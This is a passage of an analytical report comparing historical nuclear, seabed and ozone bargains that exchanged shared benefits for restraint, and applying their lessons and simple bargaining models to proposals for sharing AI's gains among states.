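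The security part of the deal was much weaker. Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994, as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter. American negotiators insisted on calling these promises "assurances", because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to send troops.

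The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it. The signatories agreed to consult one another if a dispute arose, and to seek help from the Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia has a veto on the Council.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It declined to attend consultations that Ukraine requested in March 2014. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later argued that the memorandum had only ruled out nuclear attack, but the text plainly promises more. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and eventually sent large quantities of weapons, but they did not send troops to fight.

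The assurances did not protect Ukraine once Russia decided to use force, but keeping the warheads might not have protected it either. Ukraine would have had to gain control of them while Russia, and probably the United States, tried to stop it, and Russia might have attacked during that time. Still, the bargain illustrates the commitment problem, because Ukraine permanently gave up the chance of a deterrent in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time. Ukraine's experience will make other states less willing to disarm in return for similar assurances.

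### What separated the better bargains from the worse ones?

| Bargain | Did the benefit already exist? | Did it arrive in instalments? | Could the promiser withhold it? | What security did the recipient give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 1986 | No | No, it would have followed years of research | Yes, until it handed over the technology | Its ballistic missiles |
| North Korea, 1994 | The oil did, but the reactors had to be built | Only the oil | Yes | Its main route to a bomb |
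| Ozone fund, 1990 | Mostly, as money and known substitutes | Yes | Yes, if cuts fell short | None |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Yes, as fuel, aid and debt relief | Yes, alongside the warheads | Yes, while shipments continued | The chance to gain control of an arsenal |

China, India and Ukraine mostly received things that already existed, and they could see whether these were arriving before they had completed their own part. For North Korea, this was true only of the oil. It kept its plutonium plants frozen while the oil came and ended the freeze within weeks of the last shipment. This supports Powell's case for small, matching steps, although relations between North Korea and the United States were collapsing for other reasons too.

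Withholding payment is a useful penalty mainly when the recipient cannot quickly do something worse than the original violation. If the ozone fund withheld money, a chemical plant might close later than planned, and the donors could try again the following year. But when KEDO withheld oil, North Korea had little left to lose and could readily obtain plutonium.

The successful bargains offered better payment and also demanded less, so these cases cannot show which of the two mattered more. China and India gave up chemicals for which substitutes existed or were on the way, and neither country became easier to attack as a result. Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons, which were much more important, but it did not control a usable arsenal. In the acceptance condition, B was more credible and L was smaller than in most of the failed bargains.

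These successes therefore do not prove that a better offer would have persuaded Stalin, who was already building a bomb in 1946. North Korea is the closer comparison, and its government kept a second way to develop a bomb even while it received oil every year.

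## Why did most of these promises change so little?

A good explanation should identify an obstacle that hindered the weaker bargains but was absent from the two that went best, the ozone fund and the exchange of Ukraine's warheads for reactor fuel. Six explanations are plausible, and each fits some cases much better than others.

### Security mattered more than wealth

If governments put security first, we would expect them to refuse almost any reward for restraint that would leave them exposed, and to accept quite modest rewards otherwise. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan fits this best. In October 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan at the United Nations as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. According to the Wilson Center, he warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". Many Americans put security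 first too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that General Groves thought the United States could give up the bomb only once the world had an enforceable ban on war, which he thought hardly possible.

The ozone fund fits too, since giving up CFCs cost China and India no security.

The negotiations over seabed mining count against this explanation. No state's survival depended on mining nodules, yet the United States and several other industrial countries would not accept the 1982 terms. Ukraine also fits it poorly, because it had good reason to fear Russia and still gave up its nuclear warheads, although it could not have launched them.

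### The promise was doubtful, or the wealth was far away

A recipient that doubts the promiser should show restraint only while the payments continue and keep an alternative ready. North Korea did both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to explain this way, because most members have kept their pledge for decades even though the five nuclear powers have not disarmed.

A bargain should be weaker when the promised wealth is distant or overestimated, even if everyone is honest. Seabed mining is the best example, because the International Seabed Authority has yet to collect a royalty. Another is the peaceful nuclear explosions promised in 1968, which turned out to be worth very little.

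India counts against both explanations, because its suppliers delivered promptly and it still built a nuclear device.

The effects of doubting the promiser and of having to wait for the payoff are usually impossible to separate. In the acceptance condition, p covers both the chance that the promiser keeps its word and the chance that the technology yields anything. A government that expects to receive nothing in 20 years will behave the same way whichever of the two it doubts.

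The ozone fund offers the best chance to separate the effect of a promise's credibility from the effect of its value. China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, then joined after the promise to pay for CFC substitutes became firmer. The substitutes had not become much more valuable in the meantime, so credibility probably mattered in its own right.

### Others would control the benefits

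A state that fears outside control is likely to resist a powerful shared body and become more willing to join once it can block decisions. The seabed negotiations roughly fit this pattern. Most industrial states joined after the 1994 Agreement gave them blocking votes, even though commercial mining still looked remote. But the Agreement also improved other terms, so the votes may not have been decisive.

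By contrast, dependence on American suppliers helped keep Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. A promiser can reassure a wary recipient by giving up control over the benefits, but it then has less to withhold if the recipient cheats.

### The offer served other aims

Some promisers may have cared more about propaganda, trade or alliances than about restraint. If so, we would expect the benefits to have gone to countries useful to them, whether or not those countries held back. Atoms for Peace fits this explanation well, since Fuhrmann found that suppliers mostly helped allies and the enemies of their enemies. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his book *Atomic Assistance*, suppliers also hoped for better access to oil.

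But mixed motives are normal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims of arms negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Governments have often pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

The ozone fund is the strongest counterexample to the idea that selfish promises fail, because its donors were protecting themselves and still kept paying. Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share missile defences, but it failed anyway. A promiser's selfishness therefore predicts little by itself about whether a promise will work. It matters more whether the promiser gains from the restraint or only from making the offer.

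### The shared technology helped build the weapon

On this view, restraint should be weakest where suppliers delivered the most help. India is the clearest case. Fuhrmann's finding that aid recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes also supports this view.

Miller lists 28 countries that ran or started building power reactors but did not pursue a bomb between 1945 and 2009. He finds only five countries whose energy programme came before their weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Iraq had no power reactors but came within a few years of a bomb. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. American analysts had expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor, and they underestimated its progress.

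Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation may often seriously hamper developing countries' capacity to build weapons. The danger therefore seems to come more from particular kinds of help, such as a research reactor without inspectors, than from nuclear energy generally. This explanation also cannot account for the Baruch Plan or Reagan's missile shield, because nobody shared the promised technology in either case.

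### The cases side by side

The first four columns after each bargain's name give the results of the four tests. The other six show whether each obstacle was present. These entries are judgements, and several are debatable.

| Bargain | Accepted? | Benefits arrived? | Restraint followed? | Because of the benefits? | Security at stake | Doubtful promise | Distant or uncertain wealth | Control by others | Other aims | Shared good built capability |
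|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | No | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Atoms for Peace | Mostly, but not by Moscow | Partly | Little | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | In a few states | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Deep seabed | Mostly, after changes | Few | So far | Hardly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
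| Missile defence | No | No | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Yes | Oil only | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Ozone fund | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Largely | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Fuel and aid, but not security | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The promised wealth was at least partly distant or uncertain in all six weaker bargains, but in neither of the two better ones. No other obstacle fits this pattern exactly. Serious doubts about the promise come close, but Ukraine went ahead despite weak security assurances.

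### Why inspection can block a deal that both sides want

Even a state that trusts the promiser and values the reward may refuse to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because opening their territory to inspection may itself be dangerous. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but they point out that a state could prove its honesty by allowing that inspection.

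Their model has two states. One can try to build a weapon in secret, and the other can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Under a deal, the second state offers better terms and the first holds back. Cheating does not pay if

d × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × (W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and d is the discount factor for one period. S is what the two states together gain by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is what the cheater could secure once armed, V is what it gets if the other side punishes it, and k is the cost of the attempt.

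The left side is the largest reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain by cheating. Inspectors help by raising τ.

Inspectors may also learn where the inspected state keeps its other weapons, how well it guards its leaders or how weak its army is. The inspecting state might then do better by attacking, or by building weapons of its own, than by keeping the deal. The two sides therefore cannot agree if detecting cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

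### Why a larger reward may not help

Suppose a deal is worth 100 units. The inspected state could get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so the inspecting state can keep at most 60. With light inspections, the inspecting state could get 50 by attacking, so both states would accept a deal that gives it 55 and the inspected state 45.

Now suppose that only intrusive inspections would reveal cheating, and that these inspections raise the value of an attack to 70. The two states would then need at least 110 between them, but there is only 100 to divide. Promising the inspected state another 10 would not help, because that would come out of the other state's share and make an attack more tempting.

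New wealth can solve the problem if both states would lose it when the deal collapsed. Adding 15 of such wealth would raise the deal's value to 115, more than the 110 that the states need. But if the wealth came from the inspecting state's own technology, that state could keep it after breaking the deal. Breaking the deal would then be worth 85 to it instead of 70, so the two states would need 125 and still be 10 short.

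Coe and Vaynman do not discuss shared technology, so this extends their argument. The extended argument fits the nuclear bargains fairly well, because the promiser usually owned the technology and would have kept it regardless. The ozone layer was different, because donors could not protect it alone while China and India kept making CFCs.

### How well does the model fit?

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide.

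Arms agreements have been easier to reach when checking compliance revealed little else. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators dropped a proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections and agreed on narrower ones. Inspectors could use a sensor outside a missile factory to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

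*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on two ways that dual-use technology makes the problem worse. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian versions look alike, and they are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the deal when the technology is part of many military and civilian activities.

Zaidi and Dafoe apply the model to the Baruch Plan and find it hard to imagine inspections that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Offering more electricity would not have changed that. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust the inspector. Moscow expected a hostile majority in the Atomic Development Authority, so in 1946 the inspection problem was closely connected to the fear of outside control.

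The model assumes that the states would prefer an agreement if they could verify it, but Stalin was probably not seriously open to one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that researchers should first ask whether both sides are seriously open to an agreement.

### What the promises may have bought

The promises look more successful if their purpose was to prepare for restraint rather than to obtain it directly. A promise of reactors could bring countries into a treaty, persuade them to admit inspectors and make the rules seem fair. Governments that later wanted restraint could then use a treaty that already had members, inspectors and rules, instead of having to negotiate one during a crisis.

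Some American officials thought this way early on. In a 1957 report quoted by Miller, the National Security Council expected American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology to "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". The IAEA began that year with a large role in promoting nuclear energy. By 2022, people associated it most closely with preventing the spread of weapons, according to *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022). North Korea shows the practical value of membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could find the discrepancies in its plutonium account in 1992 because it had joined seven years earlier.

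In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections are safer for a state when they cover civilian sites that contain few military secrets. Suppliers that helped countries build civilian nuclear industries, and sent inspectors along with the equipment, moved some nuclear work to such sites. The 2015 agreement with Iran relied on this difference between civilian and military sites. It provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Sharing technology can therefore make restraint easier to verify, even if no government gives up nuclear weapons in exchange for electricity.

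The seabed regime may have done something similar on a smaller scale, because companies that took contracts from the International Seabed Authority gave that body's members a chance to slow them down.

Still, the inspectors often arrived late or missed important activity. Iraq secretly pursued a bomb while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suppliers tightened their export rules only after India's test. Roberts finds in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency's conflicting goals sometimes slow its adoption of better inspection tools. He also warns that safeguards cannot be relied on to react quickly enough if a country diverts material.

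Any failure is also too easy to redescribe as preparation for a later success. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the Baruch Plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards, but the consultants behind the plan had designed it to avoid relying on inspection. The claim of a legacy is persuasive for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted lasting inspections and were promised peaceful technology in return, but much less so for Reagan's offer, which left no inspectors or institution behind.

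### How much can eight bargains show?

Six obstacles, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight bargains can cover at most eight of those combinations. The match between distant wealth and poor results could also be luck. If chance decided which two of the eight bargains escaped an obstacle, they would be the two with the best results in 1 case out of 28. If all six obstacles were spread that way, the chance that at least one would match the results would be about one in five. A match is even more likely because anyone who judges the obstacles also knows how each bargain ended.

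The bargains are not independent of one another either. Eisenhower asked for less than Baruch partly because the earlier talks had failed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of Eisenhower's programme, and Reagan reminded Gorbachev of the American offer of 1946. The wider record of arms control is also mostly nuclear. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War.

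Famous failures are probably over-represented, because historians write much more about the Baruch Plan than about small exchanges of technology for restraint that worked without a crisis. Governments also tend to make their grandest offers when restraint is hardest to get, so a high failure rate does not prove that the offers made no difference. However, some offers may have failed in private and left no public record, so failures could also be undercounted.

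Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear negotiations as a single observation and recommend studying the decisions within them, not just the outcome. The same approach helps in other cases, where one can compare China and India before and after the ozone fund, North Korea before and after the oil stopped, or The Metals Company before and after Washington offered a faster route. Other things were changing in each case, but comparing a government or company with itself a few months or years earlier avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison between, for example, Ukraine and the Soviet Union.

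These episodes suggest that a promise's credibility and timing affected restraint. Security still best explains why states that badly wanted weapons refused to stop, and the seabed dispute can't be explained without the fear of outside control. Shared technology helped states build weapons in fewer cases, most clearly in India. Propaganda and other ulterior motives explain who received help better than they explain who held back.

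For the Baruch Plan, the causes cannot be separated, since any one of several might have been enough for Stalin to refuse.

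## What do the precedents imply for offers to share the gains from AI?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several AI bargains that resemble the nuclear and seabed ones. Leading countries would share some of the gains from AI, and in return others would limit what they build or whom they supply. Some proposals are aimed at a main rival that could build the most advanced systems itself, such as China in the case of the United States. Others are aimed at the many countries with no company close to doing so. In the nuclear cases, countries without weapons programmes signed up much more readily than Moscow did, but they also had much less to give up.

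### Who offers what, and to whom?

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler made the most optimistic argument, that if AI multiplies the world's resources many times over, a country can share generously and still become far richer than it is now. Fighting for a larger share would then bring little extra benefit and put the whole gain at risk.

Suppose two states each have an income of 50, and AI could raise their joint income from 100 to 10,000. Each values every doubling of its income equally. If they share, each gets 5,000, or about 6.6 doublings. If they race, the winner gets 9,000 (about 7.5 doublings) and the loser gets 1,000 (about 4.3).

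A state with an 80 percent chance of winning can expect 6.9 doublings of its wealth from racing, so it races. If racing also has a 5 percent chance of destroying the gains and leaving both states at their starting wealth of 50, the expected figure falls to 6.5 and the state prefers to share. If AI brought no growth, the same 5 percent risk would not change its decision, because it would have almost nothing to lose. Growth also makes generosity less of a sacrifice, since one percent of 10,000 equals the two states' combined starting wealth.

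The weak point in this argument is the assumption that states care only about income. The loser of the race would be twenty times richer than before, but it would face a rival with nine times its resources. A government that fears such a rival may race even when sharing would make it richer.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) took Eisenhower's speech as a model and proposed three linked commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would also try to keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips.

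O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, suggests that the benefits could include subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing power, training and cash, and wants the recipients to lead in deciding what they need. A member that broke the rules could lose access to both chips and models.

The countries with leading AI companies would therefore have to both hold back and pay. A poorer member would mostly promise to regulate an industry it does not yet have and to keep chips from reaching non-members. O'Keefe expects the United States and its democratic allies to form the core, and leaves open whether China could join. He warns that the arrangement would be much weaker if China stayed outside and built its own advanced chips.

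In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the researcher Haydn Belfield suggests that governments could give others a reason to join such a regime mainly by offering them access to advanced chips.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) surveys ways to share the gains from AI instead of proposing a treaty. A promiser could share resources such as chips and data, access to finished AI systems, or money from profits and taxes. The paper identifies three motives for sharing. Two of them, helping poorer economies grow and helping countries shape their own technology, require nothing in return. Only the third, geopolitical motive leads to a bargain, in which a leading state ties the benefits to safety rules or uses them to win partners against a competitor.

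Other proposals are aimed directly at the rival. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, wants an international body to control the most dangerous AI and share its benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. The treaty would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

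That treaty offers little new wealth. Members could keep using existing AI and could own chips under supervision. The proposal also mentions security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and might face sanctions. By Baldwin's test, much of this is a threat, because a country that can buy chips today would be worse off than it expected if it didn't sign.

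Washington and Beijing would gain each other's restraint and joint control of the council that runs the treaty. The case for them to join depends on lowering L, the loss from holding back. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. Suppose a government values the advantage from superintelligence at 100 and its people's survival at 1,000. A 10 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 100, which cancels the advantage. The government would then lose nothing by stopping and need no reward, provided that everyone else stopped too. But Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree.

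| Proposal | Offer to a state far behind | Offer to a main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's argument | A share of a much larger total | The same, and less reason to fight over it |
| O'Keefe | AI access, computing power, training or cash | Undecided |
| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or money | Little, since sharing may serve to limit the rival's influence |
| Scher and colleagues | Supervised chips and permitted AI | Matching restraint and joint control |

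### Would a state accept Chips for Peace?

The acceptance condition gives very different results for a poor country and for China. All the numbers here are invented, including the annual discount factor of 0.95.

Suppose a country without an AI industry is promised benefits worth 100 after two years and sees a 60 percent chance of receiving them. Allowing for the delay, the offer is worth about 54 to it today. Agreeing to regulate AI companies costs it only 5 because it has none, so it should sign.

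But B includes only what the deal adds. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly. If the market would have supplied 90 of the 100 anyway, the offer is worth only 5.4, and the country has little reason to join.

Suppose China is promised a gain of 100 in ten years but thinks it has only a 30 percent chance of receiving it. After discounting for the delay, the offer is worth about 18 to China today. If China values keeping its own frontier AI at 60, it will refuse. It would refuse even if it were certain to receive the gain, because the offer would then be worth 59.9.

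Drexler's argument suggests making the reward much larger. If B rose to 1,000 and nothing else changed, the offer would be worth 180 and China would accept. But the growth that enlarges the reward probably also makes the technology more valuable to own. If L rose tenfold too, to 600, China would refuse as before. A larger total helps only if shared wealth grows faster than the value of controlling the technology, or if racing endangers the wealth itself.

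The six explanations for earlier failures also apply differently to the two recipients. These entries are again judgements.

| Possible obstacle | A state far behind | China |
|---|---|---|
| Security at stake | Little | Yes |
| Doubtful promise | Partly, since the funding is unsettled | Yes, since Washington already restricts its chips |
| Distant or uncertain wealth | Partly | Partly |
| Control by others | Yes, since core members could cut it off | Yes |
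| Other aims | Partly | Yes |
| Shared good builds capability | Depends on what it receives | Yes |

The proposal's other aims are easy to see. O'Keefe argues that sharing AI's gains would serve American security and give poorer countries an alternative to Chinese development programmes. This argument may help persuade Congress to pay, but Chinese officials can read it too, as Soviet officials could read the American consultants' arguments in 1946.

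Chips for Peace would therefore probably attract many members with little to give up, while China, whose restraint matters most, stayed out. It might still be worth having, partly because O'Keefe wants a central body to set safety standards, with inspections and with members checking one another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspectors proved useful decades later, even though the offer of reactors persuaded few governments by itself. The plan also aims to slow a non-member by denying it chips. This doesn't require China's consent, but it works only until China can make good enough chips itself.

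### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, suppliers cannot control any AI ingredient as tightly as enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI's strategic value increases gradually.

AI has so many uses that it is hard to specify what a state should refrain from doing. Hatz and her co-author observe that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but the same AI model may help one user design a medicine and another design a poison.

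Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requiring approval for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover runs as large as some that companies have already carried out.

The line would also become outdated. Researchers have estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations to train today would need fewer than 10^22 in five years, so anyone could train it without approval. For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better methods, and checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips. The 1946 consultants worried about new discoveries too, but the amount of uranium needed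 for a bomb does not fall nearly as fast.

As an alternative, Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments". Developers could continue until tests found an ability that everyone had agreed in advance was dangerous, and would then have to stop or add safeguards. Developers can easily accept this because it requires little of them at first. But once a test reveals a powerful new ability, the developer has the most to lose by stopping and the strongest reason to dispute the result.

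Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, though experts disagree about how close. O'Keefe bases the whole bargain on the ability to deny countries advanced chips, since a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other allied countries control the supply. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have already brought many restricted chips into China, that Chinese firms can eventually learn to make their own, and that freely downloadable models may be good enough for most military and commercial uses.

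Both may be right, over different periods. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls cause delay. If delay is all they achieve, an offer of chips loses value every year, because B shrinks as the recipient learns to do without them. The United States faced the same problem in 1946, when it tried to use its nuclear monopoly, which lasted only three more years, as leverage.

A country with a few nuclear weapons already has a strong deterrent, and the ten-thousandth bomb adds little. The value of AI is more gradual, since a better system may always give some advantage over a worse one. A country that holds back may therefore lose a little more each year, with no natural point at which both sides have enough.

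On the other hand, value that increases gradually suits the small, matching steps in Powell's model. A country cannot give up half its only bomb, but it can train slightly smaller models in exchange for slightly more computing power. AI Frontiers says superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, but that this is unproven. If that happened, power would shift suddenly and small steps would fail, because the promiser could stop sharing the gains without fear of the consequences.

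Eisenhower could offer uranium from the government's own stocks, but private companies own most leading AI systems, so a president who promises to share them needs a law, a tax or a contract. Some companies have made their own promises. "Broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, as Dennis and colleagues note, but a foreign government could hardly enforce it.

Companies have a lasting reason to sell abroad, much as the ozone fund's donors had a lasting reason to pay. Unlike those donors, companies do not profit from the buyer's restraint. A company loses revenue when its government cuts off a customer for breaking a safety rule, so it has some reason to lobby against the penalty the bargain depends on.

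The timing is more favourable than in most of the earlier cases. Nuclear electricity for poor countries was many years away in 1953, and seabed mining has still not begun, but people already use AI. Economists disagree about how much richer it will make everyone. Of those Dennis and colleagues cite, some expect a modest effect, while others want governments to prepare for very rapid growth within a decade. A promise of access to today's systems is easy to value, but a share in a future AI economy is still about as speculative as Mero's estimates of the metal in the Pacific.

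Verifying an AI deal may be easier or harder than verifying a nuclear one. Leading AI models need thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. But a data centre that trains a banned model looks much like one that runs permitted software, and an inspector who examines its work may learn commercial or military secrets. O'Keefe hopes that devices built into chips could report how owners use the chips while revealing little else. Such devices would ease the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspections that expose too much make a deal impossible. He acknowledges that nobody knows how well they would withstand a determined government.

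AI Frontiers favors copying the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and also lists the Convention on the Law of the Sea as a model. That convention's navigation rules have worked well, partly because most states want them anyway, but its plan for sharing wealth has not. Standards similarly work well when everyone gains from following the same rule, but less well when a state would gain by being the only one to break it.

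### What were governments offering in late 2026?

Pax Silica, an American-led coalition, is the closest real counterpart to Chips for Peace. The United States launched it in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and the minerals needed to make them. It had 24 members by June 2026, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) explains that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI, and that the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls. None of this is binding. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported a further pledge to protect supply chains together.

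Pax Silica thus has weak versions of two of O'Keefe's commitments, benefit sharing and export controls, but no safety regulation. American officials describe AI as a source of growth, not as something to constrain. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*. Washington mainly asks its partners to avoid helping China, which doesn't stop them from building dangerous AI themselves.

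China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Its stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If about 130 countries shared the places equally, each would get roughly eight a year.

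That is a small benefit, and neither report mentions anything the trainees' governments must give up in return, so it is aid by Drezner's definition. It resembles the early American reactor schools, which also delivered benefits quickly, cost little and helped to win friends.

Competition between the two sides making promises gives smaller countries more choice. Kazakhstan, which has minerals used in advanced chips, joined both groups. According to Stanciuc, the State Department then drafted a letter to warn 35 countries that they would have to choose between the groups. The letter's timing and final wording were still unclear in mid-August.

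A country that had counted on investment from both sides would see this as a threat. The letter might work on governments that badly need American technology. But a country making such a promise cannot ask for much in return if it has a competitor. A state told to regulate its AI industry strictly could turn to the other side, as reactor buyers who disliked American conditions could turn to Russia.

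In July 2025 Trump also ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications. These are commercial sales with security conditions. They serve much the same purposes as the nuclear export policy of 1955, which aimed to secure American leadership and reduce a rival's influence.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the conditions. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply such chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026; the title uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI).

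Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, although qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Brazil and Indonesia had helped to found the Chinese organisation four months earlier, but American officials said the reason was the risk that the chips would end up in China.

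The rule took effect four days after the announcement. Such speed may make sense for security, since a long warning would let buyers stockpile. But a government deciding whether to rely on American chips for the next 20 years has seen how quickly the terms can change, and should lower its estimate of p.

The rule denies China technology without offering to restore access in exchange for any particular restraint. China may not want to depend on American chips anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy with a licence, while it tried to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as harmless to American sales, but the behaviour he describes resembles that of countries that built their own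 enrichment plants so that nobody could cut off their fuel.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed on some restraint without any promise of wealth. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The two governments remained far apart on anything broader, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) shows.

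The military agreement is easy to accept because neither side has to give up a chip or a model, and probably neither wants software to start a war by itself. It may therefore be what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about, a promise to do what both sides would have done anyway. Neither side has announced a way to verify it. Still, each side gains directly from the other's restraint, which is how defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty explain that treaty's success.

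### What would a more credible offer contain?

The earlier bargains suggest four improvements: earlier delivery, payment in instalments, shared ownership and better security terms. Each has a serious drawback.

A promiser could start by sharing things that already exist. Dennis and colleagues recommend beginning with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for poorer countries. But this help is just aid unless it comes with a condition, and a recipient that gets everything at the start can leave the deal and keep the goods. O'Keefe warns of this danger with chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some forms of sharing are much easier for the promiser to stop than others.

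| Benefit | Can the promiser take it back? | Could it help build dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Online use of a model | Yes, at once | Somewhat, since users can train another model on its answers |
| Rented computing power | Yes, at once | Yes, without monitoring |
| Chips shipped abroad | Hardly | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Training for specialists | No | Somewhat |
| Cash | Only future payments | Indirectly |

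Online access and rented computing power are the closest parallels to the imported reactor fuel that gave Washington influence over Taiwan and South Korea. The supplier can cut them off, which makes them safer to promise but also makes a wary recipient dislike them. A government that ran its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign model would be very exposed if the supplier switched it off. Dennis and colleagues list coercion through this kind of dependence among the main problems with benefit sharing.

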